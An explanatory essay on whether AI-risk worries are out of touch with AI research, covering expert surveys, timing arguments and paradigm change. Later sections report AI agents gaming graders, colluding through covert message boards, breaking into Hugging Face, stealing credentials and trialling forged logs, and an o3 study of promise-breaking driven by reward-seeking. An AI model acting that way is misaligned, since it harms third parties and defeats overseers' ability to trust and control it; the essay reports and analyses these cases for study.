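# Are worries about AI risk out of touch with AI research, and how much should researchers' own views count?

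## What the objection says

AI risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, and that this deserves serious work now. A system could do this without any malice, by pursuing an objective from which its engineers left out something people care about. If the system is more intelligent than the people who wrote the objective, they may be unable to reverse what follows. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by the political scientist Dafoe and the computer scientist Russell, credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating this problem clearly in 1960. Another concern is that people might use AI to design biological weapons or disable infrastructure. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the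 founders of modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within the next decade.

The out-of-touch objection holds that people who fear an AI catastrophe do not know what AI research is like, and that those familiar with the research are not afraid. Something like it was already circulating in 2009, when a panel of the AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, reviewed worries about losing control of intelligent machines. The panel was sceptical of the "radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors" (quoted in Yampolskiy 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism*).

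### In its makers' words

The best-known image for the objection is Andrew Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars. Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and was at the Chinese search company Baidu in February 2015 when an interviewer asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng spoke for "those of us shipping AI technology" and said he saw no path from current software to software that turns evil. He said he didn't work on preventing that for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In hundreds of years there might be a colony on Mars where crowding and pollution are killing people, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

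Ng's joke rested on a technical view. He thought that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do every task or nearly every task at least as well as people, would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". His evidence was that the machine translation systems of the day had been trained on far more Chinese and English than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. Researchers often call the tools and procedures used to build AI at a given time a paradigm, a weaker notion than the scientific world-view that the historian Thomas Kuhn meant by the word. In those terms, Ng was saying that human-level AI would require a new paradigm. He also made the analogy in writing, in *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, and added that fear of killer AI was leading policymakers to spend resources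 on "a phantom". Fortune (2016) reported, however, that in March 2016 he had no objection to committees studying the question, so long as he did not have to sit on one.

By 2023 some very prominent researchers had become worried about AI risk, and the objection came to rely more on the views of the rest of the field. That May hundreds of experts, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement warning of a risk of extinction. Sara Hooker, who led the non-profit laboratory Cohere for AI, told VentureBeat that existential risk had been a "fringe topic" at a large machine-learning conference earlier that month, and that the few researchers who raised it there felt marginalised. A week after the statement, Ng's letter *Existential Risk?* passed on a similar remark from the computer scientist Chris Manning, about a "large, quiet majority" in AI who build useful software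 and do not share the alarm. Neither remark is a count of researchers' views, and Hooker was describing what people talk about at a conference, which is weak evidence of what they would say if asked.

### Four claims that run together

These statements contain at least four claims: that worriers misunderstand AI (ignorance), that present systems are far from dangerous (distance), that work done now cannot help (futility), and that the people who understand AI are not worried (authority). Ng's interview contains a good deal of all four, which may be why they so often appear together. But a person can hold any one of them without the others.

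The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) puts human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to. It still calls for research to begin at once, arguing that the research and coordination would themselves take several decades.

Ignorance can also go with less worry about AI. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 machine-learning researchers described the most important misunderstandings behind public concern about AI, and two of them said people think strong AI is further off than it is. A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that even among AI experts, those who knew least about the ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned.

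The same 2016 survey offers a mild example of the view that work on AI risk is futile. Two thirds of respondents called the problem of badly specified objectives at least moderately important. But according to figures from Slate Star Codex, 41 per cent rated working on it now "less valuable" than working on other problems in AI, and 22 per cent rated it "much less valuable". If the same people answered both questions, at least three in ten must have thought the problem at least moderately important but work on it now less valuable than work on other AI problems. That doesn't mean they thought the work was useless. Yampolskiy uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the risk but doubts that anyone can make AI safe at all.

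Hooker's remarks come close to an appeal to authority alone. In the VentureBeat interview, she said it was good that some people work on long-term risks. But she thought these risks took up too many people and too much attention, given how poorly anyone can estimate them, and left too little of both for the faults of models already in use. She did not say when AI might become dangerous.

The four claims are a small share of the objections to AI risk concern. Yampolskiy sorts more than thirty into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Distance appears under priorities as "Too Far", and futility under AI safety as "AI Safety Can't be Done Today". He files both "AI Safety Researchers are Non-Coders" and "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" under bias. The list is useful, but Yampolskiy is firmly on one side of the dispute, and by classing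 the majority's lack of worry as bias he assumes what he needs to show. Whether most researchers are unworried is a factual question, and if they are, that might be good evidence against concern.

### The 2016 exchange

In September 2016, MIT Technology Review published an article by Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Etzioni tried to quantify leading researchers' views. He was responding to *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that had done much to spread concern about AI risk. Bostrom had pooled four surveys on when human-level AI would arrive and reported a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. Etzioni objected that the sample included the participants in a conference in Thessaloniki and the members of a Greek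 AI association, and that Bostrom had given neither the response rates nor the wording of the questions.

Etzioni went instead to the fellows of the AAAI, people with a record of significant and sustained contributions to the field. In March 2016 the society sent 193 of them an anonymous survey on his behalf, with a single question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and went on: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41 per cent. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* sets out the answers:

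| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that 92.5 per cent of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". In support, he quoted one fellow who expected superintelligence to take centuries and another who called Bostrom "a professional scare monger". According to the subtitle, which went much further than the poll, few of "the people who should really know" believe AI is a threat to humanity.

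Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine. They mainly objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell was one of the fellows polled and had answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni took to mean that he did not see a threat. Bostrom would have been in the same position, since he thought that his own pooled surveys gave too little weight to late dates. The new figures were also consistent with those surveys, in which more than half of respondents had named dates over 25 years away for an even chance of human-level AI. Dafoe and Russell observed that the same poll could have run under a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

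They had some evidence on the question Etzioni left out, from Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. They also rejected the idea that a far-off risk is no concern, since the same reasoning would excuse people from thinking about climate change. And they doubted that eminent scientists can always foresee what is coming. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

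Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, welcomed the agreement that claims about AI risk should rest on data, and said that time would tell. He did not address the missing question.

Dafoe and Russell were plainly right about the inference. The poll does show that in 2016 nearly all the fellows who replied expected no superintelligence before 2041. But "more than 25 years" covers both a fellow who had 2045 in mind and the one who wrote of centuries, and 113 of the 193 fellows polled did not reply. Hinton was among the 44 respondents who gave their names, and whichever answer he chose, it has not kept him from his present estimate of the risk.

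### What researchers said worriers get wrong

The ignorance claim also got a poll of its own. In their 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, reported that most of the 118 people who answered put the concerns down largely to misunderstanding. The 74 who went on to explain themselves gave these as the most common errors (some answers fall into more than one group):

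| Error that respondents saw in worriers | Answers | Share of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Underrating the distance to general AI at the present rate of progress | 13 | 18% |
| Thinking AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 | 15% |
| Overrating the state of the art in other ways | 10 | 14% |
| Underrating the distance to general, open-ended tasks | 9 | 12% |
| Expecting AI to make people obsolete | 7 | 9% |
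| Taking too much from fiction | 7 | 9% |
| Expecting AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 | 8% |

When researchers explained what they thought people worried about AI didn't understand, much of it was a disagreement about how far AI still has to go. Grace suspected that the three complaints about progress and generality were one view, and tried to state it fairly. On this view, AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large part of what it can do, and slight variations defeat it. Building a machine that could go out into the world and live successfully even as a rat would be wildly ambitious. This described the systems of 2016, so the complaint is dated.

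Grace took this seriously at the time. She wrote that if machine-learning researchers disagreed with her about the state of their own field, it would be "truly shocking" if she were right, and she changed her guess about general AI to a later date. This is deference, which means adopting another person's belief, or moving towards it, because that person holds it and not because of their reasons. She did not defer on unemployment or on conflict with machines, where she saw no special reason to trust AI researchers over social scientists.

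Researchers may also have misunderstood what worried people believe. Grace's impression was that many AI researchers assume nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so when they meet a worried person, they suppose that person expects dangerous AI soon and put this down to ignorance. The question's broad wording made matters worse, since "people's concerns" covers both Russell's argument about objectives and newspaper stories about killer robots. Nor do the answers show that the respondents were calm. The median researcher in the same survey gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as human extinction.

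A review by the blogger Scott Alexander gives her suspicion some support. According to *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015), Alexander compared prominent researchers on both sides and had trouble finding a disagreement. Both sceptics and believers thought that a few bright people should start preliminary work, without panic or bans. He wrote that the leaders of the AI risk movement also agreed that human-level AI was still far off. The consensus against bans no longer holds. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

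### The objection as an argument

The people accused of ignorance have changed too. Ng was answering questions about Musk and Hawking, and Etzioni was answering a philosopher. When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a similar objection in September 2026, his opponents were Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He could not plausibly accuse them of ignorance about AI, so he questioned their knowledge of the world instead. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) doubts that people at these companies have "broad expertise about how the world works". He thinks they know nothing about war, and he has never seen one of them explain carefully how a hostile superintelligence would get as far as killing everyone.

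Others have stayed closer to the original objection. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI, holds that current methods will not reach human-level AI "for quite a while". In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he tells the public to ignore chief executives with a product to sell. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng still rejects the warnings and sees them as public relations meant to shape regulation.

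AI researchers disagree about the risk, so "the people who know" needs a more careful definition. A domain expert has proven skill in a field's own work, such as training AI models. A forecasting expert has a measured record of accurate predictions about the kind of question at issue. Ng, LeCun, Hinton and Hubinger are all domain experts, but that alone doesn't make them forecasting experts. The difference matters most to people who defer to experts, and some of those people are researchers themselves. *Facing ai extinction* (2023) is by a researcher who knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that colleagues must have good reasons for not worrying. The researcher decided only after ten years in the field that those reasons were mainly cultural and historical.

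The objection consists of two arguments. The first is about machines, and its conclusion is that work on the danger should not happen now, even if the danger is real. The second is about people, and its conclusion is that an outsider should not believe in the danger.

1. Today's AI systems are far from being able to cause a catastrophe.
2. Systems that could cause one will need a new paradigm, and so are a very long way off.
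3. A danger that is a very long way off does not need work now.
4. Safety work that people do before the new paradigm arrives will be useless once it does.
5. Therefore work on AI risk now is wasted. (From 1 and 2, together with either 3 or 4.)
6. Most AI researchers are not worried about a catastrophe.
7. Skill at building AI makes a person a good judge of whether AI will lead to one.
8. AI researchers hold their view because of what they know about AI, while worriers hold theirs because they misunderstand it.
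9. An outsider should defer to the better judges.
10. Therefore an outsider should reject AI risk concern. (From 6 to 9.)

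## Does distance from today's systems make the worry premature?

Ng uses his comparison with overpopulation on Mars to draw advice about what to work on from the fact that present AI systems are not dangerous. The advice follows only if two more premises hold. First, the danger must be far off in time as well as in ability, since a field can make large technical advances quickly. Second, people must get enough warning to prepare for it. Overpopulation on Mars meets both conditions, because the colony would take generations to fill, and anyone could count the colonists and still have time to act once the count began to look bad.

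### What a late start costs

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of dangerous AI within 10 years and a 25 per cent chance within 20, and that the lead time, meaning the time people need to prepare, is 10 years. If people start today, there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger will arrive before they are ready. If they wait 10 years to start, they will not be ready until year 20, and that chance rises to 25 per cent. Waiting adds 15 percentage points to the risk of being unprepared, even if everyone agrees that the danger is probably more than 20 years away.

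Let F(t) be the chance that the danger has arrived by year t, L the lead time and D the delay. The chance of being unready is F(L) if work starts promptly and F(L + D) if it starts late, so the delay adds F(L + D) − F(L). This is the probability that the danger arrives between year L and year L + D. The most likely date of arrival isn't part of the calculation. Ng could ignore the added risk because he was thinking of a danger hundreds of years away, so for him F(20) was close to zero. But he had to be nearly certain that the danger was that distant. Someone who merely thinks it more likely than not that dangerous AI is decades off can't draw the same conclusion.

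Forecasts have shortened a great deal since Ng spoke, and the better ones cover a very wide range of dates. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. On this forecast, if preparation takes twelve years, people who began in 2026 would have only an even chance of finishing in time.

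### The case for waiting

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord himself argued for leaving much of the work until later. He compared people's view of the future to nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or how best to tackle it. Someone might spend a decade on making self-improving AI safe and then find that AI was not the greatest danger, that regulation would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Later researchers would also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

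Ord thought some work should start early. He argued that work that changes an effort's direction is worth more the earlier it happens, as is work that builds skills, organisations or a supply of people and money. He suggested that an hour spent early on recruiting others could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He also allowed for some early technical research, to find out whether the risk was credible and to make the subject respectable enough for academics to take up. Ord relied on surveys that gave 2040 or 2050 as the median date for human-level AI, so he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. With a median of 2038, about twelve years are left, so nearsightedness is a weaker reason for delay.

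His point about tools fits into the lead-time example. Suppose people wait ten years and then find that the job has become quicker, and that the 15 per cent chance of arrival between year 10 and year 20 is spread evenly over those years.

| Start | Time the work takes | Ready in | Chance of being unready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 years | Year 10 | 10% |
| After 10 years | 10 years | Year 20 | 25% |
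| After 10 years | 5 years | Year 15 | 17.5% |
| After 10 years | No time at all | Year 10 | 10% |

Waiting for better tools will delay the result unless it shortens the work by at least as many years as the wait. That is a large saving to expect, especially since people who start now can also use those tools when they appear.

The worry about working on the wrong thing is more serious. If work begun today has only a one in ten chance of being the right work, and otherwise people have to start again in year 10, then starting early lowers the chance of being unready by 1.5 percentage points instead of 15. Whether that justifies the effort depends on the resources it takes and on how bad it is to be unready. For a danger that might include extinction, 1.5 points would justify a fair number of researchers, but hardly reorganising science.

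Nobody knows how much lead time safety research needs, and guesses vary widely. The guess in the 2014 World Economic Forum article was several decades. Ord considered whether the research might have many stages that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He said he was least sure of this factor, and the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. If the lead time is closer to two years than thirty, the case for starting early is much weaker.

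Researchers who start early on AI risk give up other work they could have done. Hooker complained in 2023 that long-term risks took people and attention away from the faults of models already in use. In 2015, Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times more from one fight than the world had ever spent on AI risk. At that level of spending, the diversion was too small to matter. The effort is larger now. Ord says he first heard of AI governance ten years ago as one person's proposal, and he describes it today as a field with hundreds of practitioners. This growth makes Hooker's objection more reasonable, but the objection is to the size of the effort and gives no reason to postpone all of it.

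She also held that nobody can estimate these risks well. Ord agrees that no one knows when the danger will come, but he draws the opposite lesson. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't erupt just because the experts find that outcome credible too. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists common mistakes, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

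The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best reason to expect a long warning. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argues that a new method changes the world in stages. Companies turn it into products, some people adopt the products early, and the rest of society adapts later. With language models, the method came first, then products such as code editors with AI built in, and then individuals using them to make simple apps. Narayanan stresses that people cannot tell from a model's evaluation results whether a product made from it will be useful. He and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, like those of electricity, and think existing institutions can keep it under human control.

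If they are right, people will encounter AI's faults a little at a time and be able to correct them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A more direct objection is that diffusion is a theory about adoption, and a system can do harm from inside the company that made it before there is any product to adopt, as one did in July 2026.

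### Whether anyone will recognise the warning

Waiting does no harm if a reliable sign of the danger appears early enough to leave time to prepare. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, argued that there will be no such sign. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time.

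Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are held back more by fear of looking foolish than by doubt about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows at once that leaving is acceptable. He expected AI to give warning signs but no such shared signal. When a machine does something impressive, sceptics can say the task was easier than it looked, and sometimes they are right, as he thinks they largely were about chess in 1997.

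Yudkowsky also didn't trust experts to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. At one conference, a panel of famous researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He took this to mean that the panel had no model of future progress, since anyone who knows what will be impossible in ten years should have some easier two-year predictions ready.

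A reader of Yudkowsky's essay offered a model of why the danger might never seem to get closer. Someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start, and it's still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. If AI progress depends on insights that arrive at random like this, an honest forecaster will estimate the same long wait every year until the danger arrives. Progress that comes from steadily adding computing power would be easier to track, so the model may overstate the problem.

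Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Researchers could likewise choose an AI advance ahead of time to serve as an alarm, and train themselves to act on it. Yudkowsky had already addressed this in the essay, writing that nobody had proposed such a trigger and argued convincingly for how much time it would leave or what work should wait until then.

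Nine years on, part of this looks right. AI systems now hold sensible conversations, which Yudkowsky imagined late sceptics would still be citing as something machines couldn't do, and researchers like Ng and researchers like Hinton still disagree. But the embarrassment about voicing the worry has largely gone. The heads of the leading companies signed an extinction warning in 2023. Yudkowsky expected such openness only very near the end, so either he was wrong about that or the end is very near. His argument also proves less than it seems to, because early work can begin without everyone agreeing on a sign, as long as enough capable people are convinced by the evidence there is.

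In a 2015 essay, Alexander was over 95 per cent confident that AI would eventually become powerful enough for human survival to depend on its goals, but only about 50 per cent confident that useful research was already possible and ought to start. A commenter had compared such research to Alan Turing trying to solve computer hacking in 1945, when the best advice might have been to keep the punch cards in a locked box. Alexander answered that the aim was to understand problems that would affect very broad classes of mind, not to write a conscience for an AI of 2075.

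Alexander's main example was wireheading. People with an electrode in certain regions of the brain will press the button that stimulates it thousands of times an hour and neglect everything else. He thought that any system that learns from reward has the same weakness, because it can get more reward by taking control of the reward than by earning it. He expected that the problem would not show up in simple systems. A dog-level AI would not learn to hack its own reward, a human-level AI might not be able to, and a superintelligence would. People could therefore observe early systems and wrongly conclude that a design was safe. He also cited what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while people can still stop it and changes its behaviour once they can't.

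### Reward-seeking in training

Something close to wireheading has turned up much earlier than Alexander expected. Many AI models go through reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell the difference by watching the model's behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish the two. Højmark and Scheurer work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and the experiment was a joint project with OpenAI.

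The team trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain habit and users who prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then did the same tasks. Most of the habits were matters of taste in writing code, such as using single or double quotation marks, where neither choice was better. A copy that serves users should follow the users' preference whichever documents it was trained on, and a copy that seeks reward should follow the grader's. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved, because the model could otherwise have imitated that behaviour.

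Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Let R₁ be how often the model shows a habit when the documents say the grader prefers it, and R₂ how often when they say the grader prefers the opposite. The measure is logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and a positive value means the model shows the habit more often when the grader is said to prefer it. The measure uses logarithms because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

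They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run. Across 14 coding tests, the later copies sided with the grader more, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. In a further test, which involved honesty rather than taste, the model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could complete its task only by breaking it.

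| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. The late copy was already breaking its promise at nearly the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so they did not make an honest model dishonest. Their effect shows that the model's honesty depended on whether honesty appeared advantageous.

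This supports the worry about objectives that Wiener raised in 1960. A system can learn to pursue a measurable stand-in for what its engineers want, and more training can make the problem worse. But the copies came from a run that trained only for ability, not safety, so they are not the o3 that the public used. Nearly all the tasks involved coding, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kind of task they tested. A model might focus far less on graders in ordinary conversation.

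### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use. It was the year's most striking case, and it happened outside any alignment experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research. The three investigators based their claims about the agents' beliefs and motives on the reasoning that the models wrote out as they worked.

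OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. Each had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be used that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks.

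The agents did not hand in the string because they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI was running no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting the string. Instead they spent days on schemes to fool the scorer. Some searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how it worked, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR found that learning about the scorer was a stronger motive for the attack than stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but nearly all those active at the time took part. The LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* includes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused.

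This is the problem of the badly specified objective at a scale that did real harm to another company. It also bears out the claim, which people used to treat as speculation, that a system with a goal will seek access and resources useful for many goals and will work around rules that get in its way. The agents obtained other people's credentials, gained control of internal systems and tested ways to falsify the record of their actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained such forgeries, all small trials.

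Simple reward-seeking does not explain everything the agents did. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents, occasionally under pressure from agents that had taken on the job of recruiting them. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might account for this. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was out of scope under its agreement with OpenAI.

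The agreement also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important was removed without disclosure. A reader on LessWrong still objected to the "extremely restrictive terms". The incident was not isolated. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

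These events are awkward for both sides of the argument about warnings. Alexander feared that the fault would stay hidden until systems were too capable to correct, but it appeared openly in systems that people could still switch off, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. On the other hand, about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, so the slow spread of products gave no protection. There had also been a warning. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and on 4 July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of tests, fixed the weakness it had found and wiped the store. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next evening.

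### How capable the systems are

The same investigation contains good evidence for the view that present AI is still a long way from dangerous. METR had too much material to read, so it used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, but METR found their judgement and reliability much worse than a human researcher's. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, another invented differences between two sets of records, and they often failed to pick out the most important findings. METR thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

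The attackers were erratic too. They never found a general way to fool the scorer, they sometimes clashed over who should do what, and several wrecked their own machines while testing new tricks. An organisation of 1,200 human hackers would probably have realised sooner that its opponent was imaginary.

The agents' poor judgement is not much comfort, though, because it led to the attack. Had they understood the scoring better, they would have handed in their strings and left Hugging Face alone. Sceptics usually point to the foolish mistakes AI systems make, which are evidence that the systems cannot yet do everything people do, but not that they are harmless. A system that is very good at breaking into computers and bad at knowing when to stop may be worse than one that is mediocre at both.

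There is much less evidence on whether AI systems would try to take power from people. Nearly all the agents' schemes targeted an automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. In one of the most severe cases, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. When Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, some of those still running noted that their access had stopped working and decided to wait. Most of the others had already stopped running, because many runs ended together early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish.

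None of the agents had to choose between pursuing its goal and letting a person switch it off. METR had also agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Marcus's challenge was to explain carefully how a hostile AI would get from breaking into computers to killing everyone, and this evidence does not help answer it.

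## Would safety work survive a change in how AI is built?

Someone can agree that starting safety work early would be worthwhile and still doubt that the work will last. The paradigm objection is that if dangerous AI turns out to use methods nobody has invented yet, research on today's systems may not apply to it. Ng came close to this objection when he said that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, but he did not explain why new algorithms would make present safety work useless.

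Jon Gauthier, a computer scientist, wrote an essay in 2018 after attending an AI safety workshop organised by the funder Open Philanthropy. He doubted that one large class of research would do much about the dangers of advanced AI, though he did not deny that it could be dangerous. He wanted researchers to allow for what he called a "paradigmatic gap".

### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier sorted safety research into short-term, mid-term and long-term work. Short-term work deals with practical problems such as bias or attackers tampering with training data. Long-term work is theoretical and concerns how a superintelligence could keep human values while it improves itself. Mid-term work concerns systems more powerful and more widespread than today's. It covers how to specify and supervise what a system gets rewarded for, how to prevent unwanted side effects, and how to keep a system under control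 in unfamiliar situations. Many people who do mid-term work expect it to help with superintelligence too, an expectation Gauthier challenged.

His example was the horses of New York, which numbered more than 100,000 in the 1890s. Their dung turned to dust in dry weather and flowed into ground-floor homes when it rained, and the flies it attracted helped to spread typhoid. The average horse survived less than three years of work, and owners often left the carcass in the street. Businesses grew up to sweep crossings, cart away dung and turn carcasses into glue. Gauthier admitted that as a planner at the time he would have backed better ways of removing the waste, since a growing city could not do without horses. Cars then replaced the horses and ended the waste problem, but they brought exhaust fumes and much deadlier drunk drivers. He thought nobody in the age of the horse could have foreseen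 these problems.

Gauthier drew two lessons for AI. A problem that looks pressing now may vanish along with the methods that cause it, as the manure did. And even if the problem remains, a solution designed for today's methods may not work for new ones. Runaway horses also killed pedestrians, but he thought the remedies of the time looked nothing like airbags and stop lights.

Gauthier argued that decades of safety work won't help if the work is designed for the wrong kind of AI system. His objection therefore applies even if, as people often reply to those who say that AI is far off, making it safe may take decades too. He listed nine features of the machine learning paradigm (in the engineering sense, not Kuhn's) that might change. His intuition was that most of them would be obsolete within decades.

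Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Earlier methods of building AI fell out of use, so today's probably will too.
2. The change will probably come before AI is dangerous enough to threaten everyone.
3. Many of the problems that mid-term researchers study exist only because of today's methods.
4. Where the problems remain, today's solutions will depend on parts of the old methods that have gone.
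5. Therefore mid-term work done now will probably do little about the long-term danger.

### Will today's methods last long enough?

Inferring a future change from past ones is a form of pessimistic meta-induction, the argument in philosophy of science that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably are too. Gauthier said that people deciding what to work on needed a view about this inference, but he did not say whether it was sound. AI's history gives it some support. For about three decades, most leading researchers tried to build intelligence out of symbols and hand-written rules, and when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted in the 1960s that this would fail, they treated him with contempt. An engineer from that period would have given poor advice on the safety of a modern neural network.

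But two or three paradigm changes in seventy years are too few to predict when the next one will come. If the danger arrives in 2038, a change in 2060 will come too late to undermine the work done to address it.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people want (known as AI alignment), argued for planning as though powerful AI would arrive before any fundamental change in how AI is built. He called AI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. It might be built, for example, by training a familiar kind of network with far more computing power. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10 per cent, but gave it more weight than that figure suggests because alignment work matters most if powerful AI comes soon. He guessed that an hour of this work might be worth ten times more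 if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later. Engineers are also most likely to be using existing methods if AI arrives early.

Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and that today's methods have a 70 per cent chance of lasting until an early arrival and a 20 per cent chance of lasting until a late one. Their overall chance of lasting is then 45 per cent. If we give early arrival ten times as much weight when choosing what to work on, the weighted chance is about 65 per cent.

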